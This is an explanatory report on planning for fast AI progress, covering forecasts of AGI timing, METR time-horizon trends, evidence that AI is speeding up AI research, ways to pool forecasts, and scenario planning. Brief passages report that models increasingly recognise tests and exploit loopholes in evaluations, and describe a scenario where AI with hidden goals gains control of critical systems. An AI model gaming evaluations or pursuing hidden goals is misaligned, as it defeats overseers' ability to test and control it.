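# Planning for AI progress that may arrive sooner than expected

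## Why possible rapid AI progress is a planning problem

Planning for rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means deciding now on laws, budgets, institutions and research, without knowing when very capable AI will arrive or how quickly it will change things once it does. Governments, funders, companies and the laboratories that build the systems all have to do it. The subject is young, but most of its methods come from water supply, flood defence and military planning, where people have long had to commit money decades before they know what they will need.

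The range of plausible futures is wide even over a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, treats three courses as plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or stall for lack of data or energy, continue at its recent rate, or speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2026) uses the same three courses to frame *AI Scenarios 2030*, five sketches of that year written so that officials could test their policies.

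### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. Writers also use the term in other ways, and forecast dates vary widely with the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. It also reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave dates for two developments that most readers would consider nearly the same. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor".

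Superintelligence is a higher bar, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In this literature, a timeline is a probability distribution over when a named capability will arrive. An invented example is a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, 50 per cent by 2036 and 80 per cent by 2055. People often quote only the middle date, which leaves out the early years that a planner most needs to think about.

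An intelligence explosion is very fast capability growth caused by AI doing the research that improves AI, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the popular version of this story into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building AI, that the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the other two. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also distinguishes between handing a task to AI and automating the whole process around it, and argues that neither guarantees faster progress, let alone an explosion.

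### From capability to social change

Much of the confusion about AI dates comes from conflating three events that Sarma and colleagues separate: capability, deployment and social change. A capability exists once a system has it, probably first inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when firms and agencies build the capability into products and routines that many people use. Social change begins when the effects become measurable in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists social change, so a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

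The stages can be decades apart, as they were with electricity. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came only after they rebuilt their plants around many small motors.

AI may not take as long. A company can offer a new model to most of the world through the cloud on the day of release, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might speed up its own deployment. But Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet those companies ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether the software's users are better off.

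The length of the gap is one of the main disputes in the field. The case for a long gap goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. It classes AI with electricity and the internet and argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags invention by decades. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. People who expect a short gap think superintelligence would remove these obstacles. The central disagreement is whether a very capable system would still have to wait for courts, hospitals and managers to change their habits. Today's systems provide only weak evidence on this, because nobody has yet seen how institutions respond to a superintelligent one.

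In two of GO-Science's scenarios, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most work and many new jobs appear. In Transformation Economy, firms push people out of most tasks and large numbers of cognitive workers lose their jobs. A labour ministry that knew in advance how capable AI would become would still not know which scenario it faced. For a biosecurity agency, though, capability alone matters, because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern from the day it exists, even if nobody sells it.

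### Risk, deep uncertainty and two uses of the future

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished uncertainty from risk, the term he used when the probabilities can be calculated. An insurer with fifty years of house fire claims faces risk because it can estimate how many houses will burn, even though it does not know which ones. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) addresses an extreme form of uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would produce them. They may also disagree about how to value the outcomes.

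AI progress fits the description well. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and danger. When that happens, they lack a shared model, and more data of the same kind may not give them one.

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether to assign probabilities to such uncertain outcomes. Some say the science cannot support reliable probabilities for future emissions and climates. Others reply that if experts don't give probabilities, less informed people will make up their own. Both points apply to AI. A planner can reasonably use rough probabilities as long as the plan would not fail if they turned out to be wrong.

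A forecast gives the probability of an outcome by a given date. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. For example, "a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2030" (an invented figure) is a forecast. GO-Science's Take-Off, in which leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, is a scenario, and GO-Science does not estimate its likelihood. Planners can use Take-Off to test plans even if it will probably not happen. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first establishing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating early AGI in the same way.

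The two tools go with two styles of planning. In "predict, then act", analysts make a best estimate of the future and pick the plan that does best if the estimate holds. This works when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) points out that otherwise it leads either to gridlock, because people argue over the projection and never reach the plan, or to overconfidence. The Channel Tunnel is an example of overconfidence. Most of the traffic studies left out low-cost airlines and price cuts by the ferries, and twenty years after opening, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than those studies had predicted. In the alternative, "monitor and adapt", planners start with actions that make sense across many futures, watch how events unfold and change course as they learn more.

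Lempert and colleagues tested a 2005 plan by a Southern California water agency, which had based it on a best estimate that ignored climate change. They ran the plan through 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to deliver. It failed in nearly 120 of them, costing at least 20 per cent more than the best estimate. They then tested a version with the same early actions, in which the agency compared supply with demand every five years and corrected course if the gap grew too large. That version failed in about 30. These counts are not probabilities, since nobody had said how likely each combination was, but they show that much of the plan's weakness came from having no way to adjust if the estimate was wrong. Checking every five years helps when rainfall shifts over decades, but it would be of little use against a change that takes eighteen months.

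### The planner's dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the central difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early on weak evidence may waste money or entrench a bad rule, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may have no time left to use it.

The evidence can be misleading as well as late. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. Summaries of what experts know also have trouble keeping up. The first edition of Bengio and colleagues' assessment, published in January 2025, needed two interim updates before the end of that year.

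A dispute over American AI law shows the dilemma. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wants to begin with laws that require transparency from developers, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Transparency would give lawmakers the evidence for stricter rules later. He has a good reason for this order, since laws are hard to undo and a detailed rule written too soon may protect nobody. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* accepts that the approach looks sensible but objects to its timing, because Amodei also expects "powerful AI" within one or two years and governments move slowly.

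Whether the step-by-step approach is prudent or reckless depends on how the lead time, from deciding on a measure to having it ready, compares with the warning time, from a recognised signal to the event it signals. Suppose, for illustration, that a transparency law takes one year to pass and another to produce useful evidence, and that a binding rule based on this evidence takes two more, for a total of four years. If the dangerous capability is ten years away, going step by step has almost no downside and yields a better rule, but if it is two years away, the binding rule arrives two years late. Amodei's critic is right that a person who holds the short timeline cannot plan as though only the long one were possible, but this does not mean that a hasty rule would be any good.

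### Why the likeliest case is a poor guide

The dilemma matters more because the possible outcomes differ so widely. This is partly because the same abilities can do both good and harm. A system that writes working code can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. GO-Science expects AI could bring large gains in productivity, better public services and faster breakthroughs in health and energy. It also warns of serious and "potentially even existential" harms if governments do not intervene. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects.

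Planners cannot prepare for the future in Take-Off as if it were simply good or bad, because it is both. Decades' worth of scientific breakthroughs arrive within years, and the economy grows substantially. Meanwhile, the United States and China race each other and neglect safety, and AI systems that accidentally acquired hidden goals in training gain significant control over critical systems.

When possible outcomes vary this widely, the plan that suits the most probable case can be a bad plan overall. In the following example, which uses invented figures, there is a 90 per cent chance of gradual progress and a 10 per cent chance of early arrival, meaning that AGI comes sooner than the planner's central estimate. The scores are benefits minus harms, in arbitrary units.

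| Plan | Gradual progress (90%) | Early arrival (10%) | Probability-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: assume gradual progress | 10 | −100 | −1.0 |
| B: the same, plus preparations for early arrival | 8 | −20 | 5.2 |
| C: hold AI back across the board | 2 | 0 | 1.8 |

Plan A is the best choice if AI does not arrive early, which is nine times as likely as early arrival, but it has the lowest expected value overall. Plan C avoids the catastrophe but gives up most of the benefits. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, plan B has a higher expected value than plan A when 8(1 − *p*) − 20*p* exceeds 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which happens once *p* passes about 2.4 per cent. Plan B stays ahead of plan C until *p* reaches about 23 per cent. A planner who cannot say whether the chance is 5 or 15 per cent can therefore still choose plan B.

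The example's weak point is the −100, which is as much a guess as the probability. A large enough loss in that cell would make almost any precaution look worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection themselves and add that the downsides of excessive caution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. The example supports looking beyond the most likely case, but it does not settle how much to spend on protection against the others.

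A planner can start by turning disputed forecasts into a usable range of dates, building scenarios that differ in ways that matter, and testing each policy against every scenario. The planner then faces questions of value: how much to spend on reducing a catastrophic risk, how to weigh the benefits of earlier AI against the danger, and what to do when probabilities are tiny or unreliable. After that, the planner divides effort between scenarios where AI arrives early and those where it arrives late, chooses what to do now, what to prepare and what to leave, and sets triggers for acting and revising the plan.

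## Turning disputed forecasts into a usable range of dates

A rough split of probability between early, middle and late arrival of AGI is enough for planning, as long as it covers the cases on which informed people disagree. To get one, the planner picks a single event, collects forecasts of it along with reasons to distrust them, and pools the results. Pooling takes five minutes with a calculator, and most mistakes happen in the earlier steps.

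### Choosing one event

The 2023 survey shows why the first step needs care. Its median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later milestone also requires firms to deploy the machines. Averaging the two would give a date in the early 2080s, which predicts neither milestone. The medians were also unstable, having moved 13 and 48 years earlier since a similar survey the year before, which gave 2060 and 2164. Even under a single definition, the framing of the question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

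Arguments between individuals have the same problem. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

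The 2030 and 2040 dates are for different events, so one person could believe both. Erdil's 20 per cent differs from both forecasts because it covers only one route to very capable AI and has an earlier deadline. The two forecasters probably do disagree, but finding out by how much would require asking both for the chance of the same event by the same date.

From here on, the date being forecast is when a system that meets this report's definition of AGI first exists, even if only its developer can use it. A labour ministry would use the date of deployment instead, and would have to collect new forecasts for it.

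### What the methods measure

Expert surveys measure what people who build AI believe. Knowing the technology does not make them good forecasters, and those who respond may be more optimistic than the field as a whole. Sarma and colleagues also describe a tendency to predict that AGI is 15 to 25 years away, no matter when the prediction is made, although the evidence for this comes from a small set of predictions. When Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 past predictions about AI, they could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

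Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine the estimates of many volunteers and score them for accuracy. They do well on precise questions that resolve soon. In 2020, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070, and by early 2026 it was about 2033. But a platform needs a clear way to resolve each question, so it replaces "AGI" with a list of checkable feats. These are usually easier to achieve than AGI itself, which makes the dates earlier. Where people bet real money, a distant question ties up their stake for years, so few take part, and a rich participant with an interest in AI companies can move the price.

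The best-known compute-based model is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, from 2020. It starts with an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, uses that to estimate how much might be needed to train a comparable system, and projects when developers will be able to afford that much. Its original median forecast was around 2050, and analysts who put newer trends into such models get about 2030.

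The weak point is the brain estimate, which varies by orders of magnitude. How far an error in it shifts the forecast date depends on how fast training compute grows. Training compute has been growing four- to sixfold a year, and at fivefold growth a 1,000-fold error shifts the date by only about four years. If budgets stopped rising and progress came only from chips that doubled in efficiency every two and a half years (a hypothetical rate), the same error would shift it by 25 years. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds the feedback from AI that helps with AI research, but its output depends mostly on how much of that research AI can take over, which nobody knows well. No independent team has systematically replicated either model.

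The fourth method extends a measured trend into the future. It needs the least theory, but it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau, and the measured quantity may have little to do with AGI.

Sarma and colleagues rank the resulting signals by robustness. The growth of training compute, the scale of investment, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates rate high. The continuation of scaling laws, the regularities that link more compute and data to better models, rates medium. Specific arrival dates and forecasts of economic impact rate low. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. Even the investment signal is partly circular, since the firms that spend the most also make some of the boldest forecasts. The robust signals give good reason to take early arrival more seriously than people did in 2020, but they are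 not enough to determine the year it will happen.

### The time-horizon trend

Since 2025 the trend that forecasters have most often extended is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and ran AI agents on the same ones. For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. The curve can be written as

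p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 27 hours, or that anyone could rely on it for a job of that length.

From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already reported the tenfold pace. It predicted that growth would return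 to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute spending, but growth had not slowed by November 2026.

A planner might care about tasks that take a skilled person a working month, about 167 hours. Starting from 27 hours, the trend reaches that length in nine or ten months at the current pace and in about eighteen months at the old one.

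Errors in the horizon itself matter less than this difference. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis and allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

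Equal steps on this scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this defect, because none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. Smooth exponential growth in task length could therefore correspond to almost any trend in the ability a planner cares about.

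Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, comparing extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated task length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If the extrapolated and internal figures both grew at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months, which a planner could add to the forecast. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and adding a fixed number of months won't correct the forecast.

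Results from METR's own open-ended tasks partly support Naam. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures but notes that they lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers have focused their training. Kinniment and colleagues do report progress on tasks that are hard to score, so AI may be improving on those tasks too, but more slowly.

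Measuring AI progress is getting harder as it becomes more important. Few test tasks are very long, and METR has often had to guess how long people would need for them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that a better measurement, with two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

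### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An intelligence explosion would break most trends, so evidence that AI is accelerating its own development matters especially. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval around METR's estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

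Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on algorithms and training compute, so if only algorithms improve faster, doubling the overall pace requires them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, and progress is proportional to the square root of each. With compute unchanged, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which leads Cotra to a rough guess of ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation"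 is superintelligence within a year.

The chain is reliable only if the square roots are, and its agreement with the staff's own reports is weak support. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge their own speed as badly.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation of the same data. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's models show no such jump in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. If the jump was a one-off gain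 from a training method, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new pace, whereas if AI is speeding up research and the gains compound, progress should keep accelerating. Another year of data would help a great deal in telling these explanations apart, but the early scenario might have happened by then.

OpenAI supplied a second piece of evidence in November 2026, when it published its record of pretraining loss. Before developers train a model to be useful, they train it to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown.

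This does not show that AI progress is now seven times faster. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Broader capability indices show no matching break. METR tentatively explains this mismatch by suggesting that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

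The break may also have a mundane explanation. The forum user gw notes in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary human research and unused computing power could have taken effect at once. The steep stretch would then be a period of catching up, with no reason to expect it to last. This seems at least as plausible as a surge of AI-made advances, so a planner should not count the loss data as independent confirmation of METR's finding at Anthropic.

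### How past forecasts fared

AGI has not arrived, so forecasters are best judged by their record on nearer milestones. In mathematics, they have expected progress to be much slower than it was. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI system would score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. It scored about 50 per cent, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-term questions) had given about a 2 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists had given about 9 per cent.

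In a more recent survey, run by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them gave an 81 per cent chance, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The community behind the proof checker Lean certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

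People who expected very fast progress have also been wrong. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by August of that year. They did not, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than its historical rate, but not much faster than that. Progress then turned out to be faster in 2026. Mowshowitz describes METR's estimate for Anthropic as several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* timeline. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo were right to revise their estimates given what they knew, but the revisions show how far one year's news can move an estimate in either direction.

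Forecasts of the next value in a measured trend can be more accurate. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought this was much too low, because METR had just estimated 12 hours for a new model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is loose, but the January range looks more accurate than the March view that it was much too low.

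Forecasts also affect the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned its investment around. A forecast of early AGI may attract money and talent that bring the date forward, or it may alarm a government into passing rules that push it back. If a government acts on a forecast and AGI then arrives later than predicted, the forecast was not necessarily wrong.

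Forecasters also read each other's work and often know each other. Ten estimates from people influenced by the same three essays provide much less evidence than ten independent estimates.

### Why the range should be broad

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should hold broad timelines, with probability spread over a wide range of years, and let the whole range shape their decisions. The record above supports this, since forecasters have predicted both too early and too late. A narrow range would require more confidence in one model of AI progress than anyone has good reason to hold.

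A wide range of dates also guards against treating the median as a deadline. Suppose an official's median date for AGI is 2033. If the official treats that date as a deadline, a research programme that will produce its first results in 2035 looks useless, even though the official sees an even chance that AGI will come after 2033. The official may also put off an emergency plan until 2030, despite giving AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving before then.

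A broad range of dates can become an excuse for not deciding, as some people object, and a range spread evenly from next year to 2100 would be of little help. But Ord's position does not require equal effort for every year, since effort may achieve more in some years than in others.

### Pooling the forecasts

Suppose that at the end of 2026, three forecasters put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 at 5, 20 and 60 per cent, and by the end of 2039 at 30, 60 and 90 per cent. These figures are invented. The planner calls the period up to the end of 2029 "early" and the following ten years "middle".

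The simplest way to combine the forecasts is to average them, which gives 28 per cent for early arrival. The median, or middle forecast, is 20 per cent. A third method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The forecasts for 2029 become odds of 0.053, 0.25 and 1.5. The cube root of their product is 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 0.27/1.27, or 21 per cent.

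| Pooling method | Early (2027–2029) | Middle (2030–2039) | Late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| Median | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 43% | 36% |

The average is the right choice for a planner who thinks one of the three forecasters has the correct model of AI progress but cannot tell which. Each model then gets a one-third chance of being right, and the average follows from the ordinary rules of probability. It also reflects a worrying minority view, so one reckless forecaster can raise the pooled estimate a good deal.

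A single extreme forecast has little effect on the median. If the median forecast is 20 per cent and the highest rises from 60 to 95 per cent, the median stays at 20. This is an advantage with a large group in which some forecasters are unreliable, but with three careful forecasters, using the median discards most of what two of them know.

The geometric mean of odds suits forecasters who each hold part of the evidence and express it sensibly. If all three learn the same new fact and it multiplies each one's odds by the same factor, updating before pooling gives the same answer as updating afterwards, which is not generally true of the average. However, one extreme forecast can distort the result. If the lowest forecast had been 0.01 per cent instead of 5, the pooled forecast would have dropped to about 3 per cent, while the average would still have been 27. A single forecast of zero makes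 the pooled forecast zero. Before using this method, a planner should ask whether any very low forecast reflects knowledge or overconfidence.

The choice of pooling method can change a decision. In the example from the previous section, the plan that combined gradual progress with preparations for early arrival was best until the chance of early arrival reached about 23 per cent. Above that, holding AI back across the board did better. The median and the geometric mean of odds fall below 23 per cent, and the average falls above it. This disagreement means that the two plans are close in value, so it makes more sense to look for a better plan, or to ask the forecaster at 60 per cent what the others have missed, than to search for the one correct pooling method.

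### When a year passes and nothing happens

Suppose 2027 ends without AGI. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 should fall, because part of the time has gone. If *p* is the original probability and *s* is the share of it that the forecaster had placed in 2027, the new probability is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

which is the same as multiplying the odds by (1 − *s*). If each forecaster had spread the probability evenly over the three years, *s* is one third. Their estimates fall from 5, 20 and 60 per cent to about 3, 14 and 50.

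After a year without AGI, a planner who uses the average should also give less weight to the forecaster who thought AGI most likely that year. The forecasters had put the chance of AGI in 2027 at 1.7, 6.7 and 20 per cent, and therefore the chance of a year without it at 98.3, 93.3 and 80 per cent. Weighting them in those proportions gives a new pooled forecast of 21 per cent. Equal weights would give 23, which is slightly too high. The geometric mean of odds falls from 21 to 15 per cent. By any of these methods, the combined plan is now ahead again, though only just with equal weights.

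The size of the drop depends on when the forecasters expected AGI. If they had placed just a tenth of the probability in 2027, because they thought the systems of 2029 would be far more capable, the average would fall only from 28 to 26 per cent. A planner should therefore ask forecasters for a probability for each year, because otherwise they can always say afterwards that they never expected AGI in the first year.

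All of this assumes that the only news from 2027 is that AGI did not arrive. If time horizons had also kept doubling every 3.6 months and started to carry over to open-ended work, the estimate could reasonably go up. If progress at Anthropic had settled at a steady pace, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, the estimate should fall further than the formula gives. The lower figure for 2029 also doesn't mean that the danger is receding. Someone who sees the same chance of arrival every year would lower the probability for 2029 but give the next three years the same chance they gave the last three.

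## Building scenarios that differ in ways that matter

Planners write scenarios to describe who would control very capable AI, how widely people would use it and whether it would do what they asked, since a range of dates covers only when it might arrive. A useful set of scenarios is small enough to remember, and any two in it differ in a way that would change some decision. A labour ministry and a biosecurity agency make different decisions, so they may need different sets even if they agree on every date.

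### From nuclear strategy to oil

Herman Kahn, an American physicist who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, often gets credit for inventing scenario planning. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) points out that a French school arose at the same time. The Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell knew both traditions but followed neither, asking above all that a scenario be plausible.

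Shell turned to scenarios because its planning system covered only six years, and an oil company's commitments last much longer. Pierre Wack, who led the work for much of the 1970s, began in France with two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether the government would open up the oil market. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Wack (1985) admits in *Scenarios* that they were little help, because combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies.

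Shell's first company-wide scenarios, in 1971, had the same fault. They gave managers several paths for the oil market but no basis for judging between them. Wack's team then studied the oil producers one by one, comparing each country's reserves with its ability to spend the income. No country had plenty of both, so those with the most oil to sell had little reason to pump it faster. A supply squeeze, which had seemed like one possibility among several, now looked almost certain, and the main uncertainties were when it would come and how governments would react. Much of the exercise's value came from this research, which settled some questions that had been treated as uncertain.

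The oil crisis of October 1973 made scenario planning famous, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell employees, found no solid examples of the company anticipating events better than its rivals. Wack reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 presentations. The better argument for scenarios is that they get managers to consider a disruption before it happens, though this helps only if the managers then act.

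### Korinek's three futures

In December 2023 the economist Anton Korinek urged economic policymakers to plan for several AI futures at once. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) describes three: business as usual, AGI within 20 years, and AGI within five. AGI here means AI that can perform all human work tasks, which is a stricter definition than AI that can perform most economically valuable cognitive work. Korinek gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 per cent and proposed that teams of experts update the probabilities regularly.

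A probability this loose can still settle some choices. In the invented example with three plans, preparing for early arrival was better than ignoring it if the chance of early arrival was above about 2.4 per cent, so "more than 10 per cent" is enough to reject the plan based on gradual progress. Rejecting the plan to hold AI back across the board would also require an upper limit on the probability.

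Korinek also ran the scenarios through an economic model. Wages rise at first in all three, but in the two AGI scenarios they later collapse as machines become able to replace the remaining workers. A finance ministry that watched only wages could mistake the approach of AGI for ordinary prosperity. Korinek recommends also tracking AI performance, investment and adoption.

Korinek's three scenarios differ mainly in when AGI arrives, which suits a study of taxes and welfare. Other decisions depend on more than the date, and each added uncertainty multiplies the number of possible futures. The research group Convergence Analysis combines these three scenarios with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine. A study of European competition law produced 486 combinations, and one of AI risk, with 14 variables, produced more than 15 million.

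Looking at each variable separately is simpler but can give the wrong answer. Other things being equal, a planner might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, but if safety turned out to be easy, the benefits of getting AGI earlier might make five years better.

### How GO-Science built its set

GO-Science built its first AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It began by listing five factors that were both highly important and highly uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. An important factor that is predictable belongs in every scenario, and unimportant factors can be left out even if they are uncertain.

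For each of the five factors, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team then checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, a procedure known as morphological analysis. That left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The stories were written after the vote.

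The testing stage deserves the most care because one mistaken judgement can eliminate a quarter of the combinations before the vote. Five factors with two possible outcomes each give 32 combinations and 40 pairs of outcomes to check. Declaring one pair impossible removes eight combinations, and the proportion stays at a quarter however many two-way factors there are.

In its June 2026 update, GO-Science kept the same factors but separated job displacement from adoption, since people can use AI widely without losing their jobs. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on each of the resulting six factors. Even in a scenario that scores 1 for capability, AI in 2030 is substantially better than it was in 2026.

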